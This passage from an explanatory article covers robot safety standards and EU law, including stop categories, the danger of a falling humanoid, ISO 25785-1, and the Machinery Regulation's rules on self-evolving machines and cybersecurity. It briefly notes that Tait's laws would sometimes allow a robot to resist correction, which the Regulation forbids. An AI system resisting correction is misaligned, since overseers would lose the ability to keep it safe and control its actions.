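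- It adds cybersecurity requirements.
- It takes in safety requirements, formerly in a separate document, for robots that share tasks with people.

A robot that shares a task with people may slow down or stop as somebody approaches, or limit how hard it can push if it touches them. The standard avoids the common term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that can safely hand a worker foam blocks may not be safe when it is holding a knife.

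The requirements cover security only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". They should cover an intruder who could move the arm or disable its stop, but presumably not a stolen camera feed that endangers nobody. They are still a significant addition, because a stop with two switches and a very low failure rate gives little protection if someone can turn it off over the network. ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security and refers designers to other documents.

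ISO 10218 was written for workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the robot are working adults, and not for places like hospital corridors, where there are visitors and children.

### Three ways to stop, and a robot that falls over

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1:** the motors slow the machine down under control, and then the power goes off.
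- **Category 2:** the motors slow the machine down under control and keep their power, while a monitor checks that it stays still.

IFA lists the first two as responses to an emergency-stop button, so the motors end up without power in both cases. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, as long as its brakes hold it up.

It does not suit a two-legged robot, as Brooks warned, because the motors are what keep it balanced. A rough model treats the robot as a rigid, uniform rod of height *L* toppling about its feet. Its centre drops by *L*/2, and the energy this releases goes into rotation:

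*m g L*/2 = ½ (*m L*²/3) *ω*²

Here *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and *ω* is how fast the rod is turning when it lands. The head moves at *v* = *ωL*, so

*v* = √(3*gL*).

For a robot 1.7 metres tall, *v* is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If it starts with a lean of five degrees, it hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, which leaves somebody who has just walked up and pressed the button little time to get out of the way. A real robot's knees and hips would probably fold, so it would land more slowly and closer to its feet, but it could still land on that person.

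A Category 1 stop could work better if the robot stopped its arms at once and used its legs to kneel before the power went off. A Category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but it would depend on the motors, software and battery, which may have caused the emergency. Neither stop helps if the battery fails without warning. To prepare for that, a designer could add a small reserve of energy for kneeling, or joints that resist movement without power and lower the body slowly, much as Rethink's circuit braked a falling arm. If the joints locked completely, the robot would topple like the rod.

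Standards do not yet adequately cover this problem. Companies were already using balancing robots, but according to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers some robots outside industry, does not apply in factories.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged, four-legged and some wheeled robots. By mid-2026 the standard had reached stage 30.20, at which a committee reviews a draft, so its requirements could still change. Work on a European version began on 9 January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

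Even when finished, the standard will leave gaps. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, and robots outside industrial workplaces. It would not cover a humanoid that carries sheets in a care home, where the robot might fall on people frailer than warehouse workers. A separate second part will deal with fitting the robots into particular applications.

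### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets requirements that manufacturers must meet even if no standard describes how to do so for their type of machine. It replaces a directive from 2006.

Under its rules, a hardware fault, an error in the control logic, a reasonably foreseeable human mistake, or a loss of power or network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and releasing the emergency-stop button must not restart it.

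The rule on emergency stops allows responses that suit a humanoid better than simply cutting its power. The stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger a protective movement where necessary, which would seem to include kneeling. The rule on power failure is harder to satisfy, because designers must take particular care that no moving part falls. Another rule requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn. A humanoid that collapses onto bystanders when its battery fails would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

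The Regulation sets a more realistic standard for attacks than Gourley and Melia's law that there will be no unauthorised access. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. A robot that anyone within Bluetooth range could take over would probably fail this test, because researchers' work has made such attacks easy to foresee. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not.

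The Regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", roughly those that change how they act as they learn. It requires that:

- the control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space;
- neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard;
- people must always be able to correct the machine to keep it safe.

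A hospital robot could therefore learn which lift is quickest at night, but it could not learn to exceed its speed limit around patients. The duty to keep correction possible also prevents a robot from resisting correction, which Tait's laws would sometimes allow.

Machines designed for varying degrees of autonomy must also, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and explain what they are about to do. This requirement is close to Murphy and Woods's second law, but manufacturers have a legal duty to build it into their machines.

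Their proposal for a recorder also has a partial counterpart. Autonomous and self-evolving machines must be able to record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload. But both records are solely for showing an authority that the manufacturer's machine complies. These provisions do not entitle a hospital or an injured patient to see the records.

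The Regulation lists safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, alongside vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools, among products that need specific assessment procedures before sale. Products belong on this list if they carry a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. The rule covers only the learned safety system, so a manufacturer that uses a learned model to plan deliveries can avoid the extra procedure by using a plain pressure-sensitive bumper to stop the robot. This gives manufacturers an incentive to keep safety functions simple.

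The Regulation's main list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", and this ambiguity matters a great deal for robots that run on AI models. A network that keeps learning in the customer's building clearly fits the term, but one that the manufacturer trained and then froze may not, although its mistakes can be just as hard to predict.

The Regulation does not apply to motor vehicles covered by their own EU rules, to machinery specially designed for military or police use, or to household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. It therefore does not cover a driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine, and it probably does not cover a connected vacuum cleaner.

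Where the law does apply, authorities can require a manufacturer to correct a machine, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can do this even when a machine meets every safety requirement, if they find that it is still a risk. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious breaches.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Machinery Regulation deals with attacks that could make a machine dangerous. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products more generally, so it also applies to flaws that expose a family's conversations, even if they don't affect how a robot moves.

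Manufacturers already have to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. An incident is severe if it affects or could affect a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it introduces or could introduce malicious code. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw or incident, and a full notification within 72 hours of learning of it. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month of the full notification for a severe incident.

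The reports go through one platform to a national response team and, except in special cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response teams may tell users instead. Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability.

These deadlines would not have applied to many of the robot flaws that researchers have disclosed, because manufacturers must report a flaw only if someone has exploited it. Anyone may report other flaws voluntarily. A company could ignore a researcher's emails about an unexploited flaw for months without missing the 24-hour deadline.

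The duty to keep products secure is meant to cover that case. Under the law (European Union, 2024), manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. Ireland's cybersecurity centre, NCSC Ireland, describes manufacturers in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) as responsible for dealing with flaws throughout a product's working life, but the legal minimum could be much shorter than that. IFA assumes that an industrial paper-cutting machine may run for about 20 years. A robot that ran as long with only five years of support would spend the other fifteen without guaranteed fixes. The Commission can set a longer minimum for particular types of product if it finds that manufacturers' support periods are inadequate.

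### Which dates have moved

The EU amended its AI rules in July 2026, and the change affected machinery. The position in early December 2026 is:

| Rules | Date they apply | Changed in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 | No |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act: full product requirements | December 2027 | No |
| New safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Yes |

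Until July, the EU's AI Act applied its detailed requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. The EU then moved machinery to a group of products governed mainly by the rules for each industry. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This avoids duplicated work, but the content of the new requirements is not yet known.

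The amendment did not change the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, which is still 20 January 2027 according to a paper about the change for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Shops and dealers may continue to sell machines that manufacturers lawfully put on the market under the old directive before then, so robots built to the earlier rules will be around for years.

### Slow standards and fast robots

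The strongest complaint about these rules is that they take too long to make. Sárosi found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind humanoid technology. According to figures from Rachman and colleagues, annual humanoid shipments may rise about thirtyfold between 2024 and 2026. A standard begun in 2024 that took as long as the ISO 10218 revision would appear in 2032. The European Commission has proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let companies use interim results to help show compliance, which may matter more because four years is still a long time in humanoid development.

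Controllers that use machine learning are a harder problem for safety standards than the slow pace of committees. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. The standard's usual methods are hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can review its billions of parameters as they would a program, or look up its failure rate as they would for a switch.

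Testing can partly replace those methods, but it takes many hours of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without such a failure. The fleet of 2,000 robots would accumulate those hours in under four months, while a new company with ten robots would need 60 years. The hours also have to include the situations in which the function matters. Hours that a robot spends alone in a locked warehouse, for example, provide very little evidence of how well it detects people.

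Gemini Robotics ER 2's score of 93 per cent on human proximity suggests that present models are far from this standard. Such a model can choose the robot's route, but a separate system has to guarantee that the robot stops.

That division of labour is the best argument for the existing approach. A door switch stops an arm in the same way whether a ten-line program or a large AI model is moving it, so engineers can use a well-understood stop even when nobody fully understands the controller. This works only when a simple sensor can detect the danger and stopping removes it. A bumper cannot detect bleach stored beside food, and a humanoid can become dangerous when it stops.

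Standards also affect what companies build. International standards bodies surveyed machine makers and users in 2012 and 2013, and about 90 per cent of the 715 respondents applied ISO 13849-1. People who answer surveys about standards are probably keener on them than most, but the standard still has far more practical effect than Asimov's laws, for which Clarke found almost none.

From 20 January 2027, a humanoid that a company newly puts on the EU market for warehouse work must meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on faults, power loss and stability, whether or not the standard ISO 25785-1 is ready. Until the standard is ready, the company and the inspector will have no agreed test of how such a robot may stop or what it may do as it falls.
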